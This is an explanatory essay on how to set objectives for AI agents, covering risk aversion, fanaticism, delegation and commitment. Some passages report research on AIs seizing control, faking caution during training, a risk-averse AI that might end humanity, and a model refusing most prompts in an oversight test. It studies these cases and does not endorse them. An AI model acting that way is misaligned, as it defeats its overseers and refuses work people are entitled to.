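The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so ordinary expected value strongly favors preventing extinction. Raising probabilities to the power 1.5 increases the weight of the miserable future by half and divides the weight of the happy future by more than 300, so the miserable future outweighs the happy one. Because extinction prevents both, the risk-averse philanthropist should fund the charity that makes extinction more likely.

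This does not take extreme caution. The same person would choose about 36 birds for certain over an even chance of 100. At this level of caution, the result does not depend on how likely extinction is to begin with, but it does depend on other assumptions. Preventing extinction would again be the better choice if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, or if the charities also spent enough on improving whatever future there is. For a more cautious person, these changes would have to be larger. Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction, and says he does not know what to conclude.

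Putting the caution in the utility function instead would not remove the danger. In this model, an agent that used ordinary averaging but counted harms 200 times as heavily as benefits would also favor extinction. Anyone who gives an agent a risk-averse rule, hoping it will leave the world alone, needs to check which outcome the agent will be trying to avoid.

### The St Petersburg game and the devil's offers

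In Pettigrew's model, nearly all the expected value of preventing extinction comes from a future with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. Much smaller chances can dominate a decision if the payoff is large enough. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, you toss a fair coin until it lands tails. You win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is

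½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who maximized her average wealth would pay any price to play, though half the time she would win only $2.

Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution was to let utility rise with the logarithm of wealth. The game is then worth $4 to someone with no other money. But if the prize for N tosses is e raised to the power 2ᴺ, its logarithm is 2ᴺ, and the expected utility is infinite again. A similar game has infinite expected utility under any utility function without an upper limit, because for every N some prize has a utility of at least 2ᴺ.

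Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that even finite games raise the problem. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of 10 years, then keeps offering new tickets that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

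Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: it gives up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better.
- Timidity: at some point it refuses to accept a tiny drop in probability in return for a larger payoff, however much larger the payoff is.
- Non-transitivity: it sometimes ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

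If a theory is never timid, each ticket can be exchanged for one it ranks higher, and by transitivity it ranks the last ticket above the first. An expected utility maximizer is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's risk function r does not help by itself. If r squares probabilities, a chance of one in 10²¹ is weighted as one in 10⁴², but the payoff can grow enough to more than compensate.

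Suppose that y years of life have a utility of y/(y + 1,000), which never reaches 1. You would exchange your ticket six times, until you had a 99.4 percent chance of a million years, and then stop. You would not let your chance of living fall to 99.3 percent for any number of extra years. Refusing a chance at a trillion years to avoid so small a drop in probability seems strange, but it may seem less strange than accepting all 50,000 exchanges.

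### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson (2020) thinks we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his paper *In defense of fanaticism*, he imagines that you can donate $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to speculative research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. There is a tiny chance that your donation would let the research succeed and create infinitely many blissful lives. If the value of lives adds up without limit, the research has the higher expected value, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the other charity could save a billion people.

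Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

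These experiments show that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, which weakens the case against fanaticism but doesn't support fanaticism itself. Wilkinson defends it by arguing that the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is similar to the devil's offers. If you accept every attractive trade of a little probability for a lot of value, you will eventually accept the gamble on positronium.

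### Impossibility results for unbounded utility

A further problem for fanaticism is that unbounded utilities conflict with very plausible principles about gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published proofs of this in 2022. One version uses a game like the St Petersburg game, in which each prize is worth more than twice the one before.

Suppose a game has prizes with utilities of 3, 9, 27 and so on, won with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Someone offers to replace each prize with a coin toss between the next prize and nothing. The first prize, a certain 3, becomes an even chance of 9, which is worth 4.5. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new game should be better than the old one.

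| Utility of the prize | Nothing | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 |
| New game | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 |

The pattern continues for the larger prizes. The new game is the same as the original, except that the most likely prize is now nothing instead of 3, so it must be worse. An agent with unbounded utilities therefore has to deny that replacing every prize in a gamble with something better always improves the gamble.

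The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs proved related results in 2021, showing that people with such preferences violate a version of the independence axiom that covers infinitely many outcomes. Like the agent that paid $5 to give up an option, these people sometimes pay to avoid information or choose a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not rule out unbounded utility, because they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes. If an agent with unbounded utility gives even a tiny probability to ending up in a St Petersburg game whatever it does, then every option has infinite expected utility, and the agent cannot choose between them by comparing expected utilities. It therefore cannot ignore infinite games just because it is very unlikely to be offered one.

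### What it costs to limit utility

A designer can avoid these problems by giving the utility function an upper and a lower limit. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that an upper limit is right for every good, and find a lower one especially implausible. With a lower limit, once the world contains enough suffering, another billion years of torture counts as making it almost no worse. An agent might then accept that torture to avoid a tiny risk of something only slightly worse than what it already expects.

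Limits on value also make decisions depend on distant events that nobody can change. Suppose an agent values the world at v/(v + 1,000), where v is the number of good lives ever lived. It can save 10 people for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving 10,000. If there have been no good lives so far, saving the 10 is worth 0.0099 and the gamble is worth 0.0091, so the agent saves the 10. If there have already been a million good lives, the gamble is worth about ten times as much as saving the 10. The agent would therefore have to find out how many people lived well in ancient Egypt before deciding. Wilkinson considers this implausible, as do Beckstead and Thomas.

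The designer could restrict v to people whom the agent can affect. This avoids the difficulty, but the objective would no longer measure how good the whole world is. Another proposal treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This handles the 50,000th ticket, but it implies that a tiny change in probability can make an enormous payoff worthless.

If someone really values lives without limit, no bounded objective can be perfect for her in the stronger sense, because its expected values would misrank some of her gambles. If she accepts a limit after reflection, the skeptic's premise still holds for her, but the designer has to choose the 1,000 in the formula. With no good lives so far, an agent that used a billion instead would take the 1 percent chance of saving 10,000. The owner can choose the number only by working out which long shots she would want the agent to take.

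## How much risk an agent should take on behalf of others

An owner who knows which long shots she likes can tell her agent to take them. But many agents choose for people who have never stated a preference about risk, or for several people who disagree. An objective that is correct for one of these people can be wrong for another, so the designer has to decide whose attitude to risk the agent should follow.

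### Matching an agent to its user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Both expect a 50 percent chance of getting into the popular restaurant and are certain of a table at the mediocre one. Nate tries the popular restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant that weighted each restaurant's rating by the chance of getting a table would have them both try the popular one.

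The assistant has to find out how cautious Kate is, even if, as a skeptic would say, her utilities should already include her caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices do not predict their real ones, and that different ways of measuring attitudes to risk give inconsistent results. If the assistant asks Kate about imaginary lotteries, it may misjudge her attitude to risk.

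An agent that takes risks on behalf of others can be designed as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or as an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Human professionals vary in the same way. A personal assistant can work out with a client how to act for her, but a lawyer also has to follow the profession's standards. Developers have their own reason to set limits, since they may share the blame if a reckless user's agent harms someone.

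### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whom an artificial agent should represent if it cannot bear moral responsibility itself. It could represent the individual user, or the company or regulator that controls many such agents. She calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that the answer affects how much risk the agent should take.

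Suppose an agent can take 30 for sure or an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 on average, but a cautious user could reasonably prefer the 30. Now suppose a company's agents face this choice 1,000 times, and the results are independent. Always taking the sure option yields 30,000, while always gambling yields 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50 × √1,000, or about 1,600. Gambling does worse only if fewer than 300 of the gambles succeed, which has a less than one in 10³⁵ chance of happening.

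In a similar example from Thoma, a rescue center can either save one person for certain at one accident or take an even chance of saving three at another. She thinks someone facing this choice once could reasonably save the one. But over a hundred independent choices, the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

Cautious users have no reason of their own to accept the company's policy, because a gamble is no better for one user when others gamble too. About half of them would end up with nothing. If the payoffs were money, the company could pool the winnings and pay everyone about 50. Then even cautious users would want the agents to gamble. A rescue center cannot redistribute lives this way.

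Thoma sees reasons for both answers. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and letting users choose their own settings respects that. It also seems unfair to blame a car's owner for a gamble that makes sense only when the results are added up across all of a company's cars. But designers settle thousands of choices at once, and programming each agent to be cautious would almost certainly make the total result worse. Thoma thinks the right answer may depend on the context.

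The user's attitude to risk matters most when she bears the results herself, as Kate does at dinner. A rescue center's operator is less entitled to act on his own caution, because the victims bear the risk. If people don't know beforehand which accident they will be in, or which victim they will be, the risk-neutral policy gives each a better chance of rescue.

Designers usually have an agent maximize the average value of its objective. As Thoma points out, this makes the agent risk-neutral about achieving its goals, which suits the company designing it. A skeptic can reply that designers should specify the objective correctly, but they would still have to decide whose objective to specify.

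### When the gambles share an error

The case for risk neutrality depends on the gambles being independent, and gambles taken by copies of one program often are not. Suppose all 1,000 agents rely on the same belief, which has an even chance of being true, and every gamble succeeds if it is true and fails if it is false. The company then gets either 100,000 or nothing. The average is still 50,000, but the standard deviation rises from about 1,600 to 50,000. The company now faces a single gamble, as the individual user did, and may reasonably prefer the sure 30,000.

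Much weaker connections also matter. If each of n gambles has a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1 between the gambles, the standard deviation of the total is about 15,900, ten times what it would be if they were independent. Adding more agents would barely reduce the risk per agent, because the shared part of the risk doesn't average out.

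A car company could therefore be neutral about risks that are largely independent from car to car and cautious about risks that all its cars share. Whether one pedestrian stumbles has little to do with whether another does, so those risks average out over many cars. If the software cannot recognize pedestrians at dusk, every car has the same fault every evening.

### Agents that can be cut off

An agent can act cautiously or recklessly even if its designer asked only for the highest average reward. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when their budget runs out. In one example, the budget is a user's patience with an AI assistant. Each answer raises or lowers it, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. If 10 points remain, the assistant can lose at most 10, however much harm a bad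 answer does.

| Response | Possible results | Average | Average if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

When it has one answer left to give, the assistant chooses the very detailed one, although the moderate one would be better for the user on average. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change this choice, because the assistant's expected loss would still be at most 10. The designer could instead raise the reward for asking for more detail to above 9.

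If the assistant has many answers still to give, it is cautious. It asks for more detail until the user has enough patience to stay after a bad answer, then switches to moderate answers. This caution can be sensible, because staying in the conversation lets the assistant earn more reward later. A skeptic would be right to call the recklessness near the end a misspecification, because the agent's objective leaves out losses that the user still has to bear. An objective that counted all of them would favor the moderate answer even at the end.

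### Training AIs to be risk-averse about resources

Some researchers would deliberately make AIs more cautious than their owners. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes this as a backup in case an AI ends up with the wrong goals. Such an AI might try to seize control because it has little to lose. Thornley and MacAskill would pay AIs for cooperating, and train them so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Their proposed utility function is

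u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth, including expected future payments, and α sets how cautious it is. Utility never reaches 1, however rich the AI becomes.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe and a 50 percent chance of leaving it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

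0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds if x is at least $394. Spread over time, this is about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand about 98 percent of the universe.

This AI maximizes expected utility and satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its caution comes entirely from the shape of its utility function, so the proposal gives no support to the view that maximizing is the problem. It supports the skeptic's claim that designers can put caution into the objective. But few owners would themselves prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill recommend this attitude because it limits the damage if the AI's other goals are wrong, which is no reason to hold back an agent whose objective is known to be perfect. (A principal may also give a delegate a different objective because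 of how other people will respond, which is a separate reason.)

An agent that refuses one favorable bet but accepts a thousand might reason that it should abandon its caution, and this function prevents that. With α at 0.01, the AI values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it prefers a certain $40. It values a thousand independent gambles like this at about $38,000, so it still prefers a certain $40,000, even though the chance that the gambles pay less than that is under one in a billion. This consistency may keep the AI cautious, but a company would not want its profits managed with the same attitude to risk.

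Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI needs to be risk-averse only with its own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's.

### Where the proposal could fail

The payments work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that a very powerful AI might be too confident of winning. They hope weaker AIs will cooperate first and help with the research needed to make later AIs safe. A critic may answer that the payments would then only delay a rebellion until it was more likely to succeed.

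It is also hard to buy good work that nobody can yet evaluate. An AI could be paid for safety research that only looks sound. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. If that takes five years and the AI discounts future money by 10 percent a year, the $394 would have to rise to about $633. This works only if the AI trusts the promise and people do become able to judge the work.

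Training may not produce the intended attitude to risk either. Developers can test an AI on gambles over thousands of dollars, but not on a real chance to take over the world. An AI with other goals might also fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill report early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. They also argue that caution is easier to train than good values, because developers can calculate which gamble the AI should choose and many different levels of caution would be enough.

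The most serious problem for the choice of objective is how heavily the function weighs losses. With α at 0.01, an AI would turn down an almost certain fortune to avoid a one in 100 million chance of losing $2,000. If it applied this attitude to human welfare, it might refuse useful instructions, or even try to end humanity to prevent a tiny risk of a worse fate, much like Pettigrew's risk-averse philanthropist. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this attitude with the goal of maximizing welfare. They prefer to combine it with following instructions within limits.

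### How much risk AI models take

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured AI models' existing attitudes to risk. In one test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which varied from 5 to 15. The amount at which it switched to the sure option showed how much it valued the gamble. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because it switches between 9 and 10. OpenAI's full-size models moved toward risk neutrality, from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6.

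In another test, models chose for themselves, for another AI or for a person. Some were more cautious when choosing for a person, while others made no distinction.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |

Tests with small stakes may not predict what a model does when more is at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would give up about 8 percent of that to avoid the risk. For Claude Opus 5, the share rose from about 5 percent to about 15 percent.

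Mikaelson and colleagues also tested models on realistic situations, such as investing teachers' pensions or accepting a new level of human oversight. In nearly all of these, most newer models chose whichever option had the higher average outcome. Older models usually calculated the averages correctly too, but more often based their choice on the details of the situation instead. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen situations. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In the oversight case, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first.

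A model that chooses cautiously in these tests may not be averse to risk itself. When Opus 5 chose the safer pension fund, it explained that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. An agent that simply maximizes expected utility could make the same choice for the same reason. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. They also tested only even-odds gambles, so their results provide little evidence about how models treat a tiny chance of disaster. A model's answers to test questions may also differ from what it does when it acts for someone.

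## When other people respond to how the agent chooses

People can predict how an agent will choose and change their own plans accordingly, unlike a coin, which lands heads equally often for cautious and reckless gamblers. As a result, an agent can do badly by its objective even when that objective is exactly right and the agent has no false beliefs. The attacker that beat KataGo, by contrast, relied on positions that KataGo misjudged.

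### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes a flood plain where it would be better if nobody lived. Suppose 100 families would each gain 2 from living by the river. Floods would cost each family 10, and the government could prevent them by building levees for 500.

Once the houses are there, levees costing 500 prevent 1,000 in damage, so a government that maximizes total welfare builds them. The families know this, so they move in. Together they gain 200, but the levees cost 500, so society loses 300. If a law stopped the government from ever building levees, no family would risk losing 10 to gain 2, and society would lose nothing.

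The government considers all the future effects of the levees, but by the time it decides, the houses are already there, and its decision can no longer discourage anyone from building them. Patents raise the same problem. Once a company has invented a drug, letting everyone copy it would be best, but companies that expected this would have little reason to invent drugs. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan beforehand but the planner will later have reason to abandon it.

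### Inflation that nobody wants

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example is monetary policy, which *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) worked out in more detail. Workers and employers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper and employers hire more people. The central bank would welcome this, because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the level best for society.

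Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect, both in percent. Suppose that society's loss is

½π² + ½(π − πᵉ − 2)²

The first term is the cost of inflation. The other is the cost of too little employment, and it disappears if inflation is 2 points higher than people expected. The bank has exactly this objective and chooses inflation each year after people have formed their expectations. Its best choice is

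π = (πᵉ + 2)/2

| Inflation people expect | Bank's best choice | Society's loss | Loss if the bank chose zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

People who understand the bank will expect inflation of 2, because that is the only expectation the bank would match. If they expected zero, the bank would choose 1, and if they expected 1, it would choose 1.5. So inflation is 2, unemployment is no lower than usual, and the loss is 4. If the bank could make a binding promise of zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be 2.

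In this model, nobody is fooled and everyone agrees on the goal. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even if all households have the same tastes.

A central bank can sometimes do better by giving up its freedom to choose policy. If people expect inflation of 2, a free bank that chooses zero causes a recession and a loss of 8. It can achieve a loss of 2 only by changing what people expect, which requires giving up that freedom. Fischer (1988) recalls that until 1977 the case for binding rules looked weak, because a free bank could always adopt any desirable policy. The skeptic defends maximizing in much the same way.

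Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for investment. In each round, economists estimated how firms behaved, the government chose the best policy assuming firms would keep behaving that way, and the firms adapted. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy steadier. But the process eventually settled on a policy that was clearly worse than never varying the credit, even though the economists were by then predicting firms' behavior correctly.

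### A central banker with the wrong objective

Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could write monetary policy into law, with new rules taking effect only after two years. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can also gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker gives inflation c times as much weight as society, inflation settles at 2/c. If c is 4, inflation is 0.5 and society's loss falls from 4 to about 2.1.

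Appointing someone who cares only about inflation would leave employment exposed to shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, that come after people have formed their expectations. A good banker would allow some inflation to soften these shocks. Suppose that each year a shock raises or lowers employment by 2, with equal probability.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Society's average loss |
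|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's own) | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.47 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 4 |

The best weight in this example is about 3.2. Rogoff proves more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

A different wrong objective can do even better. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* considers a bank that weighs inflation and employment as society does but aims for inflation below the best rate. In the example, a bank that aims for −2 is tempted to overshoot by 2, so inflation averages zero. The bank also responds to shocks in the best way, and the average loss is 3, the lowest any binding rule could achieve. This exact match holds only if changes in employment do not persist from year to year. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, find that Rogoff's banker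 can still be useful alongside such a target if people learn something about the shocks before they sign wage contracts.

In these models, society knows the correct objective but does better by giving the banker a different one. Following the skeptic's usual advice, to find the correct objective and give it to the agent, would therefore leave society worse off. Society also has to stop itself from overruling the banker, because once people expect zero inflation, inflation of 1 scores higher than zero on society's own objective.

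### Delegates with different motives

Appointing someone with different motives can also make a threat believable. The economist John Vickers begins *Delegation and the theory of the firm* with a passage from Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that extortionists use sadists to collect their money. A victim may doubt that a businesslike extortionist would hurt her after she has refused to pay, but she is less likely to doubt that a sadist would.

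Vickers applies the idea to a monopolist facing a possible competitor. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 alone, 5 if it shares the market and 2 if it starts a price war, which would ruin the competitor. A manager who maximizes profit would share the market, so the competitor enters and the monopolist earns 5. If the manager is known to enjoy price wars, the competitor stays out, and the monopolist earns 10 without starting one.

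Delegation can also help a firm against a competitor that is already in the market. Suppose two firms have no costs and each decides how much to produce. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If both maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner could convince her rival that she will make 6 units, the rival would cut back to 3, and she would earn 18 by making 6. But she could then earn 20.25 by making only 4.5, so the rival has no reason to believe her. She can solve this by publicly hiring a manager whose pay leads him to maximize profit plus 3 for every unit he sells.

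| Who pays a sales bonus | Bonus per unit | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 0 | 4 each | 16 each |
| One owner | 3 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners | 2.40 each | 4.8 each | 11.52 each |

When both owners choose their managers' incentives this way, each earns less than if neither could. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, trace this result to Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), and Steven Sklivas (1987). Each owner gains by adding a bonus whether or not the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

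If firms with similar products compete on price instead, the results reverse. Owners then penalize their managers for extra sales, which keeps prices high, and both firms earn more than they would by maximizing profit. So an owner needs to know how her rival will respond in order to give her manager a useful wrong objective. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, also doubts that contracts combining sales and profit are easy to use in practice.

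### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier applies similar reasoning to people acting for themselves. He points out that when each person directly maximizes her own utility, the result is often worse for everyone than some alternative. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 1. Defecting is better whatever the other person does, so two maximizers both defect and get 2 each. Agreeing to cooperate does not help, because each expects the other to break the agreement.

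As the philosopher Stephen Darwall explains, Gauthier concludes that the theory that people should maximize their utility is self-defeating, because people who follow it tend to do worse by its own standard. Gauthier recommends constrained maximization, which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements with people who will keep them too, even when breaking an agreement would yield more utility.

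This works only if people can tell who will keep an agreement. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, who recognize one another 90 percent of the time and defect when they don't. If they mistake an ordinary maximizer for one of themselves 20 percent of the time, their average payoff is 2.35, compared with 2.2 for ordinary maximizers. At 40 percent, their average falls to 2.25, and that of ordinary maximizers rises to 2.4.

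Critics also doubt that constrained maximization is rational once the other person has cooperated. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes Gauthier as arguing first that it is rational to acquire the disposition to keep agreements, and then that it is rational to act on it. But someone who wants the most utility and knows the other person has cooperated can get 4 units of utility instead of 3 by defecting. Roh (2005), in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?*, argues that Gauthier's arguments fail as long as he defines rationality as maximizing.

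A designer can decide that an agent that keeps agreements will serve her better, even if she hasn't settled the philosophical question of whether each of its choices is rational.

### Telling delegates to fear a harmless outcome

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) show how two rivals can both gain by giving their delegates a wrong objective. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. By default, both delegates raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

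The countries agree to forbid armies but tell their delegates to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war.

| | Real value with armies | Value given to unarmed delegates | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The unarmed delegates face the same choice as the armed ones, with the same numbers, so they should presumably make the same decisions. If the armed delegates would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and every other result stays the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because both countries are certain to do at least as well as before, and neither has to predict what the delegates will do.

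The countries could instead forbid armies and give the delegates the true values. Demanding the desert would then be better whatever the other delegate did, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. But a country that had expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would refuse this arrangement. With the false value, each delegate has as much reason to back down as before. A delegate will sometimes give up the desert and get 0, when with the true objective it would have demanded the desert and got 1. Each country accepts this because its rival's delegate has the same false objective.

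The argument depends on delegates playing games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible but not certain, because a quarrel between diplomats may frighten people less than a war, whatever payoffs each is assigned. Making conflict less harmful can also encourage people to risk it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, warns that agents may make higher demands if they expect such an arrangement to protect them, which would give the other side reason to refuse to take part.

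### Choosing the best commitment

A skeptic can reply that all these people are still optimizing, only at another level. The government chooses the best law, the owner the best contract and the country the best instructions. A maximizer that could choose between freedom and a binding promise of zero inflation would choose the promise, because it would lose 2 instead of 4. Barro and Gordon similarly say that a bank without binding rules finds the best policy available to it, and that a bank with such rules just has different options.

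This reply is right, and it means that these cases do not count against the correct objective as a way of judging commitments. But it gives up the claim that an agent with the correct objective should always take the highest-scoring option in front of it. The owner may do better with an agent that keeps a costly promise or pursues a different objective. (This is another case where the standard for judging results differs from the best procedure for making decisions.)

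The skeptic could also add to the bank's objective a penalty for breaking promises. When people expect zero inflation, breaking the promise reduces the loss by only 1, so any penalty above 1 is enough to make the bank keep it. If society cares about promises for their own sake, the penalty corrects the objective. But if society cares only about inflation and employment, the penalty makes the objective wrong, and society adds it because of how people will respond.

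### Commitments that nobody can see or believe

A commitment that nobody knows about cannot change what other people do. Suppose an owner secretly gives her manager the sales bonus of 3. Her rival still makes 4 units while her manager makes 5.5, so her profit falls from 16 to 13.75. If neither owner can see the other's contract, each does best by having her manager maximize profit, and each earns 16 instead of 11.52.

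How well the central bank's promise works also depends on whether people believe it. Suppose the bank is bound to zero inflation, but people think there is only a 50 percent chance that it is. They will expect inflation of 0.67, because an unbound bank would choose 1.33. The loss is then about 3.6, only slightly better than the loss of 4 when the bank is openly free to choose. If people think the chance is below 41 percent, the bank does better without the promise.

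If people half believed a bank that was free to break its promise, the bank's loss would be only 1.8. Banks therefore have a strong reason to fake commitments, which makes genuine ones harder to believe.

A central bank can sometimes earn trust by keeping its promises. Suppose people expect zero inflation until the bank breaks its promise, and then expect inflation of 2 the next year. Breaking the promise reduces this year's loss from 2 to 1 but raises next year's from 2 to 4. The bank therefore keeps its promise if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one. In a follow-up model, Barro and Gordon found that reputation could enforce some rules but generally not the ideal one.

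Software could make some commitments easier to verify. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe programs that read each other before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates if the other is identical and defects otherwise, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. It is much harder to verify that a human delegate is following a false objective. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for commitments that people can check by watching the players' actions.

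Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken. Two players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Instead of playing directly, the players first agree on what they will do and what they will pay each other for each combination of "dare" and "swerve", then each writes one of the two words on a slip of paper. They now get −2 each if both write "dare" and 4 each if both write "swerve". If only one writes "dare", that player gets 5 and the other gets 3.

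Every new number is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players face the same strategic choice with results that are at least as good. They can keep their true objectives and play for themselves. But if both write "dare", they have to accept −2 each, though both would rather tear up the slips and take 4 each. If they expected to tear up the slips, daring would no longer be risky and they would be playing a different game.

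Being able to make believable commitments can also make conflict worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verifying each other's actions takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done. Their successors then cannot reach a deal, whereas agents still free to choose could have lowered their demands.

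## Satisficing: settling for good enough

The skeptic's sixth premise is that a best option exists and that finding it takes no time, effort or money. Both parts can be false. For example, someone selling a house may have to answer today's offer before she hears tomorrow's, so she can't compare them all.

### Selling a house one offer at a time

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon used this seller to explain what became known as satisficing. She sets an acceptance price and takes the first offer that reaches it.

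Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to sell by the third day.

| Acceptance price before the last day | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| None (she takes the first offer) | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | $16,875 |
| $19,000 | $15,855 |
| $16,250 on the first day, $15,000 on the second | $16,953 |

The last rule is the best possible. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day is the average price the seller would get by refusing that day's offers and choosing as well as possible afterward. On the second day that is $15,000, the average offer on the third day, and on the first day it is $16,250.

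So the best rule here is also to take the first offer that is good enough, and the skeptic can call this maximizing with the cost of search included. Simon answered that people rarely know enough to calculate such a rule. This seller would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. Without those probabilities, she will probably start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust. Simon thought people's standards generally work this way, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are not.

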